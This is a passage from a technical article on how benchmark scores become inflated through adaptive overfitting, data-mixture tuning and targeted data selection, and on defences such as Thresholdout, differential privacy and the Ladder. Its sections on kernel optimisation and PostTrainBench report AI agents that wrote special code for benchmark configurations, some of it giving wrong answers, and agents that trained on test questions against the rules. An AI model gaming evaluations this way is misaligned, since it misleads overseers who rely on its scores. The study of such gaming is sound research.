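In the gaming example, all the measured configurations used degree-2 polynomials. Claude wrote a fast path for that case and a slow one for everything else, so the hidden configuration, which had degree 3, ran on the slow path. In the overfitting example, Gemini's kernel was fast when the data were spread evenly, but the hidden data were concentrated on a few values. Two of the 11 gaming cases were more serious, because the kernels gave wrong answers on the hidden configuration.

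"Gaming" here describes the code and doesn't require intent to deceive. It is also hard to separate from overfitting. One kernel that Gallego counted as gaming had no special path. Claude's rewrite of a shared routine was fast in the measured setting but overloaded the processor in the hidden one, where the kernel ran at a third of its original speed. An AI model graded the cases first, and a second AI grader that hadn't seen the first one's answers chose the same category in 15 of 21 cases.

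The 30% excludes four more kernels that passed the test but contained special code for the hidden configuration, which the task descriptions had revealed by mistake. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the searches, the special code it had prompted disappeared. Most of the new kernels still transferred, but one of GPT-5.5's ran at 0.68 times the starting speed on the hidden configuration, down from 2.31 times with the disclosure.

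The study used one type of chip and ran a single search for each pair of task and model, so the 30% figure is rough. The shortcuts appeared quickly. Claude wrote its degree-2 path in the fourth round, whereas several hundred queries produced little visible adaptive overfitting in the study by Bertran and colleagues. A strict limit on queries would therefore be much less effective against benchmark-specific gains than against the slow accumulation of lucky edits.

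Gallego also calculated how many configurations a statistical guarantee would require if each counted as one example and each of ten rounds revealed only whether the new kernel beat the old. With the benchmark's three configurations, the bound on the error is 1.33 times the full range of the score, so it rules out nothing. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations, and they would have to be drawn at random from the population of interest, not taken from a fixed list as the benchmark's three were.

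### When several benchmarks protect

The same reasoning applies to whole benchmarks. For a developer who wants a method that works on every reasonable test of honesty, each honesty benchmark is a single example, so a suite of four is a very small sample. Even for one method fixed in advance and four benchmarks drawn at random, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the average is at most 61 points too high, at 95% confidence. Any protection that a handful of benchmarks gives against overfitting therefore has to come from how they differ.

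Suppose an agent tries 150 methods on a benchmark with no sampling error. Each method's gain is the sum of a real improvement in the ability and an effect of the benchmark's quirks. Across methods, the real improvement has a standard deviation of 2 points and the effect of the quirks has a standard deviation of 4. The table gives the top-scoring method's expected lead over the average method.

| Benchmarks that guide the choice | Lead on those benchmarks | Lead on an unseen benchmark | Real improvement |
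|---|---|---|---|
| One | 11.8 points | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Four with unrelated quirks | 7.5 points | 3.7 points | 3.7 points |
| Four with the same quirk, which the unseen one lacks | 11.8 points | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Four with the same quirk, which the unseen one shares | 11.8 points | 11.8 points | 2.4 points |

Developing a method on four benchmarks with unrelated quirks leads to a lower score but a better method than developing it on one. This advantage disappears if all four share the same quirk, and if the unseen benchmark used for the final check shares it too, the final result will still look excellent.

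Refusal is one such quirk. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents spend a week improving a larger model's safety scores on ten kinds of behaviour at once, with Petri as the scorer. The highest-scoring model got 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted model, and did better on nine of the ten behaviours. The researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests, and every model that scored between those two failed the same check.

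Selection then favored passing the refusal check as well as scoring high on the benchmark. The accepted winner had a measured refusal score of 1.047, above the limit of 1.024, and passed only because its margin of error extended down to the limit. When higher benchmark scores tend to go with more refusals, the best model that passes will tend to be one that barely passes.

An agent can also overfit to several benchmarks separately. The evaluator in the main experiments returned a result for each benchmark, so an agent could in principle find a separate trick for each one and raise even the geometric mean without improving the underlying behaviour. This takes more work than finding a single trick, and the audits suggest that it was not the main source of the gains, but longer searches would make it easier.

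Variety in training also seems to help. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of Tülu 3 on a wider range of instructions, its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The gain extended to new kinds of instruction, but a developer who looked only at IFEval and IFBench would have missed the drop on AlpacaEval 2.

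Agents can't close this gap by validating more carefully on the data they have. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) tested agents on datasets for monitoring the health of machines. The agents' models fitted even the way the data had been collected, and the agents could validate them only against what those data contained. The paper calls for a shared benchmark that spans many sources.

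Gallego advises hiding conditions that a model can't guess. Cryptographic standards allow only a few values for some parameters, so a model can write special code for each one even if the hidden test values never leak. Problem sizes are harder to guess because they can take many more values. Two of GPT-5.5's kernels had special code for grids whose widths were powers of two, such as 256 and 1,024. The hidden tests exposed this by using widths of 192 and 1,536.

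## Choosing training data by benchmark score

A benchmark can influence a language model that never trains on its questions, because developers often choose training data by benchmark score. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a collection of up to trillions of tokens. The collection combines sources such as web pages, scientific papers and computer code, and the proportions of these sources are called the data mixture. If developers try several mixtures and keep the one that does best on a mathematics benchmark, the final model will probably do better on that benchmark, even if its training data contain none of the questions.

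### Mixture tuning

Comparing mixtures on a large model would cost far too much, so developers compare them on small ones. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, gave an influential version of the procedure:

1. Draw many mixtures at random and train a small "proxy" model on each. Liu and colleagues trained 512 proxies with 1 million parameters, each on a billion tokens.
2. Score every proxy on a chosen target, such as a benchmark suite.
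3. Fit a regression model that predicts the score from the shares of the sources.
4. Predict the scores of many more mixtures and choose the best. A million predictions take less than ten seconds of processor time. To make the choice more robust, Liu and colleagues averaged the top 100 mixtures.
5. Train the large model on the chosen mixture.

Benchmark information enters at step 2 and reaches the large model through the choice of mixture.

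The procedure works only if mixtures rank in roughly the same order for small and large models. Liu and colleagues checked this on 64 models a thousand times larger than the proxies. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Training all 512 proxies took about 2% of the compute needed to train one of the larger models. The mixture also made a large difference to benchmark scores. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the 64 models' scores ranged from 18.9% to 33.5%.

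The target in these experiments was how well the proxies predicted unseen web text, so benchmark scores did not guide the choice of mixture. Benchmark scores did guide the choice for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the developers trained about five proxies for each source or topic and scored them on a benchmark suite. Models this small can only guess at many of the questions, so the developers measured how well the proxies predicted the text of the correct answers. They then fitted a separate regression for each task and chose the mixture with the best predicted average score across tasks.

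*Olmix* (2026), a later paper on this procedure, compares seven such methods and reports that only its own accounts for how often a mixture would repeat scarce data.

The Olmo 3 developers tuned the data mixture in three rounds, first for web topics, then programming languages, then scientific PDFs. They kept earlier choices fixed, so each round depended on earlier benchmark results. The mixture of web topics had far more text on science and software than the original web data. It improved the average result of a 1-billion-parameter model, although results on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. When the developers switched to a benchmark suite that emphasised mathematics, coding or question answering, the procedure chose a mixture that favoured the same ability.

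### What nine bits can do

Suppose developers list 500 mixtures in advance and keep the one with the best benchmark score. Nine bits are enough to identify their choice, since log₂ 500 = 8.97. If the benchmark influences the large model in no other way, the description-length bound limits adaptive overfitting to 2.2 points on 10,000 questions, with 95% probability.

A regression model lets developers choose from many more mixtures than they tested. Even so, describing a mixture of 17 sources, as in *RegMix*, takes at most 64 bits if every share is a whole percentage, so the limit is 4.9 points.

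Neither figure limits the benchmark-specific gain, because the number of bits depends on how many options the developers had, not on how much those options differ. Choosing between a mixture with multiple-choice exercises and one without carries only one bit, but it could change the score on a multiple-choice benchmark by many points. The model learns the skill from the exercises, which contain far more information than the choice to include them.

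In the earlier example of 150 methods tried on one benchmark, eight bits were enough to identify the winner, but 9.4 points of its 11.8-point lead came from the benchmark's quirks.

### Selecting documents that resemble a benchmark

Developers can also select individual documents by their resemblance to benchmark questions. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, call their version benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. It uses the benchmarks' training examples and has three steps:

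1. Convert the benchmark examples and a sample of 10 million web documents into vectors, so that similar texts lie close together.
2. Have each benchmark example rank the documents by similarity, and score each document by the best rank it gets from any example.
3. Train a fast classifier to recognise the top 10% of these documents, then use it to rank the whole collection and keep the best part.

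Even the top documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

The researchers compared BETR with DCLM-Baseline, an established filter, by training models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used ten standard benchmarks and 39 others, and targeted BETR at one group or the other.

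| Training data | Average on the 10 standard benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8% | 46.3% |
| BETR, targeting the 10 | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |

Targeting the ten standard benchmarks raised their average by 1.7 points and lowered that of the other benchmarks by 2.1. A developer who looked only at the standard ten would have seen a clear improvement. In smaller experiments across a range of model sizes, the same targeting matched DCLM-Baseline with 55% of the compute, so the gain was valuable to anyone who cared about those ten tasks.

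The gain doesn't come from leaked test questions. In a smaller experiment, the average on the ten benchmarks was 62.3% when BETR used the benchmarks' training examples and 62.4% when it used their test examples. Removing web documents that overlapped with test questions changed the average by only 0.2 points.

The effect was much stronger when BETR targeted a single benchmark. A model trained on documents chosen to resemble WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, scored 72.2% on that benchmark. The same model scored 27.7% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Targeting MMLU instead raised the MMLU score to 53.0%.

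A varied set of target benchmarks reduced this problem, but a few were not enough. When Mizrahi and colleagues added the 39 benchmarks to the target set one by one, results on the standard ten did not improve from the first benchmark to the fifth, then rose steadily. They also point out that benchmarks influenced DCLM-Baseline too, because its developers chose the filter's examples of good text by testing candidates against benchmarks.

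### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean any practice that brings knowledge of an evaluation task into training, such as adding question-and-answer exercises to pretraining data or choosing a data mixture by benchmark score. They wanted to know how much of the recent progress in language models such practices explain.

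They tested 56 base models, meaning models that have had pretraining but no tuning as assistants. The benchmarks were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted the formula

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, r is the accuracy from guessing and c is the point at which additional compute starts to help. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

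The researchers then trained all the models on the same data before each test, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the remaining difference between them was small and no longer statistically significant on either benchmark. By one measure of the best accuracy available at each level of compute, progress since November 2023 was about a sixth as large as it had appeared.

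Another experiment suggests that much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from skill at answering multiple-choice questions, rather than from memorised test questions or greater knowledge. The standard method for scoring ARC and HellaSwag, two other multiple-choice tests, checks which answer text a model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, a large lead appeared on the same questions. When they scored MMLU by the probability of each answer text, the newer models' lead disappeared.

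The advantage still helped people who wanted to use these models without further training. But the adjustment shows that they couldn't tell from the original scores which model would be best after task-specific training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a lot of relevant data, which may be expensive or unavailable. The method also can't easily correct for training on a company's private data.

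### Contamination and legitimate specialisation

Contamination, the leakage of test material into training data, can raise the score on the leaked questions without improving performance on new ones. Training on the test task, by contrast, improves performance on new questions of the same kind, so removing leaked questions does not correct for its effect.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) classifies contamination by how test information leaks. It can leak through related examples on both sides of the split, near-copies of test examples, or repeated queries to the same holdout. Mixture tuning leaks information through repeated queries, so searching the training data for test questions would not detect it.

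Contamination doesn't always raise scores. The Olmo 3 developers found whole validation or test sets in some public training datasets. When they removed the overlapping documents, scores fell substantially on some benchmarks, including two reading-comprehension tests, but the model did better on GSM8K, which had leaked completely. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to a difference in format between the leaked questions and the test.

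Whether training for a task is legitimate depends on what the developer claims. A company that needs a model to fill in customs forms has good reason to choose training data that make it better at this. Its score on that task becomes misleading if the company presents it as evidence of general ability, or compares it with the score of a model that had no such preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

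Training data that closely resemble one benchmark can also improve scores on others. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the Olmo 3 developers generated 100 similar problems with solutions. Training a model on this material mixed with web text raised its score by 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 points on GSM8K, another mathematics benchmark. Some of the improvement may have come from the additional training on web text, and both benchmarks were among those the developers used to guide the project.

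### Development and held-out suites

Developers can detect benchmark-specific gains by using some benchmarks for development and holding out others for a final test. The Olmo 3 team used a suite of 43 tasks during development and held out four benchmarks, which it did not run on the model before release. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the previous generation, reports that gains on development tasks largely carried over to held-out ones. It recommends that all developers state which evaluations they kept unseen.

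A broad development suite already prevents some data choices that would improve a few skills at the expense of others. In an experiment on the second stage of pretraining, the Olmo 3 team tried a mixture that left out its usual question-answering and instruction data and added more mathematics, code and reasoning data. The resulting model scored 3.5 points higher on mathematics and 4.4 higher on code than the model trained on the final mixture, but 7.2 lower on questions that require a written answer. A team that tracked only mathematics and code would have preferred the experimental mixture.

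The held-out results let readers check the remaining gains. The table compares Olmo 3 with its predecessor and with Marin.

| Model | Mathematics, development | DeepMind Math, held out | Code, development | LBPP (coding), held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 61.9 | 29.6 | 39.7 | 21.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 53.9 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| Marin 32B | 49.3 | 26.7 | 30.8 | 17.3 |

In mathematics, Olmo 3 led its predecessor by 8.0 points on the development tasks and 7.6 on the held-out benchmark. Its lead over Marin fell from 12.6 points to 2.9. Gains specific to the development tasks could cause such a drop, but so could a difference in difficulty between the tests, since a point on one is not equivalent to a point on another.

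Each ability has only one held-out benchmark, so the result also depends heavily on which benchmark the developers chose. The smaller Olmo 3 model scored 54.7 on the development mathematics tasks, compared with 16.9 for Gaperon 8B, another open model. On DeepMind Math, the held-out benchmark, Gaperon scored 34.1 and the Olmo model scored 23.7.

Held-out benchmarks can also share quirks with the development suite. One of the four held-out benchmarks, MMLU Pro, is a harder version of MMLU, which the team used throughout development. Once a team has seen the held-out results, those results can influence its next model.

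### Agents that train a model for one benchmark

Research agents can now do this kind of optimisation themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small base model, the name of one benchmark, a GPU for ten hours and internet access. It could score its model on the benchmark as it worked but was not allowed to train on the test data. The final score came from the same benchmark.

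Agents in the study trained a separate model for each combination of seven benchmarks and four base models. Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official assistant versions. Part of the gain came from learning the format of the test. The base models often failed because they answered in the wrong format, and showing them a few solved examples raised their average to 18.1% without any training.

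Agents did best on function calling, in which a model must turn a request into a correct software command. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's base models to 89%, while Google's assistant version of that model scored 67%. Rank and colleagues warn that training for this benchmark alone makes a model "more task-specific and less general". Google's version also had to handle conversation, reasoning and many other tasks.

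In more recent results from *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol worked with a different base model. The agent's models scored 93.5% on function calling, against 84.0% for the official version, but only 13.6% on creative writing, against 49.2%. The agent's overall average was 36.5%, against 44.8% for the official version. This comparison overstates the agent's relative performance, because its average combines the scores of seven specialised models while the official score comes from a single one.

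In *PostTrainBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average function-calling score from 1.5% to 75.9%. Agents typically wrote fewer than ten versions of a training script, so picking the luckiest version might have added several points, but it can't explain a gain this large. *PostTrainBench* scored each model only on the benchmark that the agent had worked on, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to other tests of function calling.

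Some agents broke the rules. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, repeatedly trained on the function-calling test questions, which were available online in a file labelled as training data. Rank and colleagues had a language model inspect every run and replaced the score of any flagged run with the untrained model's score, but they note that the inspecting model can make mistakes.

Other violations were closer to ordinary data selection. Claude Opus 4.6 examined which test questions its model got wrong and generated training data for those weaknesses. Kimi K2.5 read the evaluation files of a medical benchmark and wrote examples with the same themes and grading criteria. Rank and colleagues count both as contamination, although neither agent copied the questions. BETR also selects text that resembles a benchmark. It normally uses the benchmark's training examples for this, but its results were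 nearly the same with the test examples. A ban on using test questions would therefore barely change the benchmark-specific gains from this kind of selection.

Newer systems make the search for data more systematic. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several, including DataMaster, which organises alternative ways of preparing data into a tree and records its findings for later attempts. Another, ANDES, uses diagnostic reports to guide what training data it generates next.

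## The reusable holdout: answering with thresholds and noise

A developer who wants to reuse one holdout for many experiments can change how holdout queries are answered. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose giving the analyst full access to the training data but access to the holdout only through an algorithm. The algorithm ensures that no answer depends much on any single holdout example, so the analyst learns almost nothing about individual examples and can't fit a model to their quirks.

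### Differential privacy

The condition comes from research on confidential data. A hospital may want to publish statistics about its patients without revealing anything about any one of them. Differential privacy requires that changing one person's record should barely change the probability of any published result. Formally, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible outputs,

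Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

For small ε, the factor e^ε is about 1 + ε. The term δ allows for rare failures and can be zero.

The simplest way to meet this condition is to add random noise to the score. Changing one of n holdout examples moves a score by at most 1/n. If the algorithm adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero) with scale σ, the answer is private with ε = 1/(σn) and δ = 0. With 10,000 examples and a noise scale of 1 percentage point, ε is 0.01.

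### Why private answers prevent overfitting

Suppose an agent chooses a model using only private answers, with δ = 0. The model's expected score on the holdout can then be only slightly higher than its expected population performance:

1. Replace one holdout example with a new one from the same source. The probability that the agent ends up with any particular model changes by a factor of at most e^ε.
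2. The chosen model's expected score on the original example is therefore at most e^ε times what it would be if that example had not been in the holdout.
3. If the example had not been in the holdout, it would be just another new example for the model, and the expected score on it would equal the expected population performance.
4. The same is true of each of the n examples, and so of their average.

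With ε = 0.02, the holdout score is at most about 2 points too high on average. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) credits this observation to Frank McSherry.

Even when the average error is small, occasional errors can be large. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the work on guarantees that hold with high probability. Jung and colleagues prove such a guarantee with a thought experiment. After the last answer, the holdout is drawn again from all the holdouts that could have produced the same answers, in proportion to their probability. The answers must still be close to the scores on this new holdout, so they must be close to the average score over all these possible holdouts. Privacy keeps that average close to population performance, because the answers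 reveal little about any one example.

*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains two further properties that make differential privacy suitable for adaptive queries. First, anything an analyst derives from private answers alone is just as private, so the guarantee does not depend on how an agent reasons. Second, private answers can be combined, though the guarantee weakens as they accumulate. If each answer has privacy parameter ε, k answers together have a parameter of kε in the simplest analysis, and roughly ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ)) in a tighter one that allows a small δ.

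The combined ε becomes large when an agent makes many queries. In the earlier case of 10,000 examples and 1 point of noise, 1,000 answers have a combined ε of about 1.6 for δ = 0.00001, which is too large to guarantee any limit on overfitting. With a million examples and the same noise, the combined ε would be about 0.015, which limits the average inflation to about 1.5 points.

### Thresholdout

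Thresholdout, the main algorithm that Dwork and colleagues propose, saves privacy by using the holdout only when the training data give a misleading answer. The developer sets a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. The algorithm first adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to the threshold. It then handles each query as follows:

1. If the budget is zero, refuse to answer.
2. Calculate the model's score on the training set and on the holdout.
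3. Add fresh noise of scale 4σ to the threshold for this query.
4. If the gap between the two scores is no larger than the noisy threshold, return the training score.
5. If the gap is larger, return the holdout score plus noise of scale σ, reduce the budget by 1 and draw new noise for the threshold.

In step 4, the analyst gets a number it could have calculated from the training data, so it learns only that the gap was small, which it could usually have predicted. In step 5, the number is calculated from the holdout, so Thresholdout deducts from the budget. Suppose at most ten of 1,000 queries fail. Recording which ones failed takes about 78 bits, compared with 1,000 bits if any number of them could fail. With the settings in Dwork and colleagues' proof, a query is very unlikely to use up budget unless its training score is wrong by more than half the error the developer is willing to tolerate.

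The table shows three queries with a threshold of 4 points, a noise scale of 0.5 points and a budget of 2. The first noise draw raises the threshold to 4.3, and a new draw after the second query lowers it to 3.5. The fifth column also includes the fresh noise for each query.

| Query | Training score | Holdout score | Gap | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 81.1% | 0.9 | 3.1 | 82.0% | 2 |
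| 2 | 91.0% | 82.5% | 8.5 | 5.1 | 82.1% | 1 |
| 3 | 85.0% | 81.2% | 3.8 | 5.0 | 85.0% | 1 |

Thresholdout detects overfitting in the second model, which has memorised much of its training data. The third model has overfitted by less than the threshold, so Thresholdout's answer for it is 3.8 points above its holdout score. An agent that kept the model with the highest answer would choose the third, although the second did best on the holdout. Thresholdout limits the error in each answer, but it doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of models whose holdout scores differ by less than that limit.

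### An experiment with no signal

To show what the method prevents, Dwork and colleagues generated data in which no variable predicted the label. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random variables and a label decided by a coin flip. An analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each. From these, the analyst took the 500 with the largest training correlations and combined them in a simple vote.

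No classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on new data of this kind. Yet with an ordinary holdout, the vote averaged more than 63% accuracy on both the training set and the holdout over 100 repetitions. Hardt and the same co-authors also published this result in *Science*.

The 63% follows from the selection rule. By chance, about 500 of the 10,000 useless variables pass the test in both sets, and their correlations average about 0.015 in the direction of the vote. Together they shift the vote by 500 × 0.015 ≈ 7.6 towards the right answer, and the vote's standard deviation is √500 ≈ 22.4. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive 63% of the time.

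With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted the holdout, and the reported accuracy was a valid estimate. The threshold was 0.04. Two chance correlations for the same variable usually differ by less than that, so Thresholdout would mostly have returned the training correlations, and the analyst would have learned little about the holdout. By a similar calculation, choosing the best 500 variables on the training set alone would give a training accuracy of about 70% and a holdout accuracy of about 50%. A gap that large triggers step 5, and the answer is close to 50%. When the two accuracies were within 4 points, the reported figure could be off by up to 4 points.

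In a second experiment, 20 of the variables had a weak but real connection with the label. The analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout did not hide the real pattern.

These experiments have only two rounds, in which the analyst first checks the variables and then tests one combined model. Dwork and colleagues also used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires, and replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise. The experiments show that the method can work when the conditions of its guarantee aren't met, but they don't test a chain of hundreds of edits.

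### How much data the guarantees need

For m queries, a budget of B, a tolerated error of τ and a failure probability of β, the simpler of the two guarantees for Thresholdout requires about

n = 1,536·B·ln(4m/β)/τ²

holdout examples. The table compares this with two alternatives for 1,000 adaptive queries, with 95% probability that every answer is within the tolerated error. One alternative scores each model on its own fresh set of examples. The other adds normal noise to every answer, and its figures come from the bound of Jung and colleagues.

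| Method | Examples for answers within 10 points | Examples for answers within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholdout, budget of 10 | 17 million | 1.7 billion |
| Fresh examples for each query | 530,000 | 53 million |
| Noise on every answer | 270,000 | 29 million |

If the developer had fixed all 1,000 models in advance, 530 examples would have been enough for the first column and 53,000 for the second. By these formulas, Thresholdout needs less data than using fresh examples only after about 32,000 queries, and only if no more than ten of them exhaust the budget.

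In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) improved the analysis, reducing the number of examples needed to answer k queries with noise from the order of √k/τ^2.5 to √k/τ². Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is a tenfold reduction when the tolerance τ is 1 point. Jung and colleagues then improved the constants, which determine whether the method is usable. With their bound, noisy answers need less data than fresh examples after about 300 queries, at a tolerance of 10 points.

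Even so, the bound is of little use at the size of most benchmarks. With 50,000 examples, the size of ImageNet's validation set, it guarantees answers to within 10 points for only about 40 adaptive queries. Splitting the same examples into separate pieces and using a new piece for each query gives that guarantee for nearly 120. Jung and colleagues themselves wrote in 2019 that this line of research had had "little impact on practice".

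The guarantees may be far too pessimistic, especially for Thresholdout. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) attacked both methods on 5,000 examples and compared the errors with the best proven limits. For noise on every answer, the limit was within a factor of 2.5 of the real error, even after 50,000 queries. For Thresholdout, the limit was much higher than the real error, and the gap grew with more queries. In another test, with more than 5,000 examples, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 queries with errors of at most 10 points, although no useful guarantee applied at that size.

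Rogers and colleagues turned this into a method called Guess and Check. It uses one part of the data to guess an answer and a margin of error, for instance with Thresholdout, and checks the guess on the other part. If the guess fails, the method returns a rounded score from the second part and requires more evidence in later checks. With 30,000 examples, only 4 of 40,000 checks failed, and the stated margins were almost always within a factor of two of the real error. But only about 200 of the 40,000 queries were adaptive, whereas nearly all queries in a keep-or-revert loop are.

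### Noise hides small improvements

Noise also makes it harder for an agent to recognise real progress. The table shows what happens when a developer adds normal noise to every score on a holdout of 10,000 examples. The second column covers the boosting attack described earlier, in which an analyst combines 1,000 random answer sheets for coin-flip questions. The last column covers an ordinary edit that raises true accuracy by 0.2 points and changes whether the model is correct on 4% of examples.

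| Standard deviation of added noise | Holdout score of the combined sheet (true accuracy 50%) | Chance that the better model gets the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 84% |
| 0.25 points | 58.9% | 69% |
| 1 point | 54.5% | 56% |
| 5 points | 51.0% | 51% |

With 1 point of noise, the attacker can still inflate the score by 4.5 points, but the agent's decision about the edit becomes little better than chance. The attacker combines 1,000 answers, so much of the noise cancels, while the agent compares only two. The agent could reduce the noise to 0.1 points by asking for each score 100 times and averaging the answers, but each repetition reveals more about the holdout, so this would undo most of the protection.

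Early in a search, when edits gain several points each, noise of this size does little harm.

### Models that fit their training data perfectly

Thresholdout has a more basic problem with large neural networks. An image classifier may get 100% of its training images right and 80% of new ones. This 20-point gap is normal for such a model and doesn't mean the agent has done anything wrong, but it exceeds any sensible threshold. Every query then uses one unit of budget, so an agent running 12 experiments an hour would use up a budget of 10 in 50 minutes.

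Dwork and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't require the comparison score to come from the training set. A developer could use a search set instead. The agent would see its scores on the search set without restriction, and Thresholdout would compare them with scores on a second, protected holdout. If each set has 5,000 examples, the two scores of a model with 80% accuracy would normally differ by less than 2 points, so chance alone would rarely push the difference past a threshold of 4 points.

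This version works as an alarm. In the earlier keep-or-revert example with coin-flip answers, the search score would pass 54% after about 200 attempts, while the score on a protected holdout would stay near 50%. Thresholdout would then start to return answers near 50% and use up its budget. Until then it would confirm the inflated search scores, so the agent would fit noise for about 200 attempts without a warning. A lower threshold would warn earlier but raise more false alarms. The alarm also would not detect benchmark-specific gains.

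### When the budget runs out

Once the budget reaches zero, Thresholdout stops answering queries, even about models that have not overfitted. The developer must then collect a new holdout, end the search, or give up the guarantee and return ordinary scores from the old holdout. Guess and Check can always keep answering, but its margins of error can grow until they are useless.

In theory, the budget grows roughly with the square of the number of examples in the holdout. But agents that share a holdout and exchange results must also share its budget, so one agent that keeps submitting badly overfitted models can use it up for all of them.

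### Use with research agents

None of the agent experiments from 2025 and 2026 described in the earlier sections used Thresholdout or added noise to scores to protect the holdout. Sun and colleagues review several systems that statistically test an agent's changes, using error budgets, sequential tests or hidden audits. Their own method adds no noise and returns only an accept or reject decision to the agent. They mention "privatized summaries" of the results as a possible future extension.

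The closest recent use is a leaderboard algorithm by Allouah and Duchi for benchmarks with several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks. It keeps a new result only if a noisy test finds that the result clearly beats earlier ones under some weighting of the criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, the holdout needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions k. If the number of criteria grows with log k, the holdout must grow with √k, as for general adaptive queries. Their experiments measured how well simulated attacks work against leaderboards without this protection, so the algorithm still needs a test with real agents.

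## Coarser feedback and limits on queries

An agent can fit a holdout's quirks only as far as its feedback reveals them, so a developer can also protect the holdout by giving less feedback. In 2015, Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard rule that shows a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far. Unlike Thresholdout, it adds no noise.

### The Ladder

The organiser first chooses a step size η, such as 1 percentage point. For each submission, the Ladder does the following:

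1. Calculate the submission's score on the holdout.
2. If this is more than η above the best published score, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

Suppose the first submission scores 80.3%, so the Ladder publishes 80%. A second scores 80.9%, and the Ladder shows 80% again because the gain over the published score is less than 1 point. A third scores 81.4%, and the Ladder publishes 81%. An agent that made these submissions couldn't tell whether the second was slightly better than the first or much worse.

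Blum and Hardt require only that the Ladder's best published score stay close to the population performance of the best model submitted so far, not that every model receive an accurate score. This weaker requirement avoids the limit of about n² adaptive queries that applies to methods that must answer every query accurately.

The proof relies on counting the possible histories of published scores. With a 1-point step, the published score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. Knowing which submissions raised the score, and to what value, is enough to reconstruct everything the Ladder has shown. The logarithm of the number of such histories is roughly (1/η)·ln(k/η) for k submissions, whereas with exact scores it grows in proportion to k. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every model that could follow from some history gives a sampling error of order √(ln(k/η)/(ηn)).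 The step adds an error of up to η. Choosing η to balance the two errors gives a total error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for exact scores.

On 10,000 examples, with the best choice of step, the Ladder's error is provably at most about 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 19 points for a million, so the guarantee barely weakens as submissions accumulate. The earlier bound for exact scores was already 68 points at 1,000 submissions. The Ladder's guarantee is still loose, because 16 points is more than the 10 points that the boosting attack gains from 1,000 exact scores on a holdout of this size.

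### A step that adjusts itself

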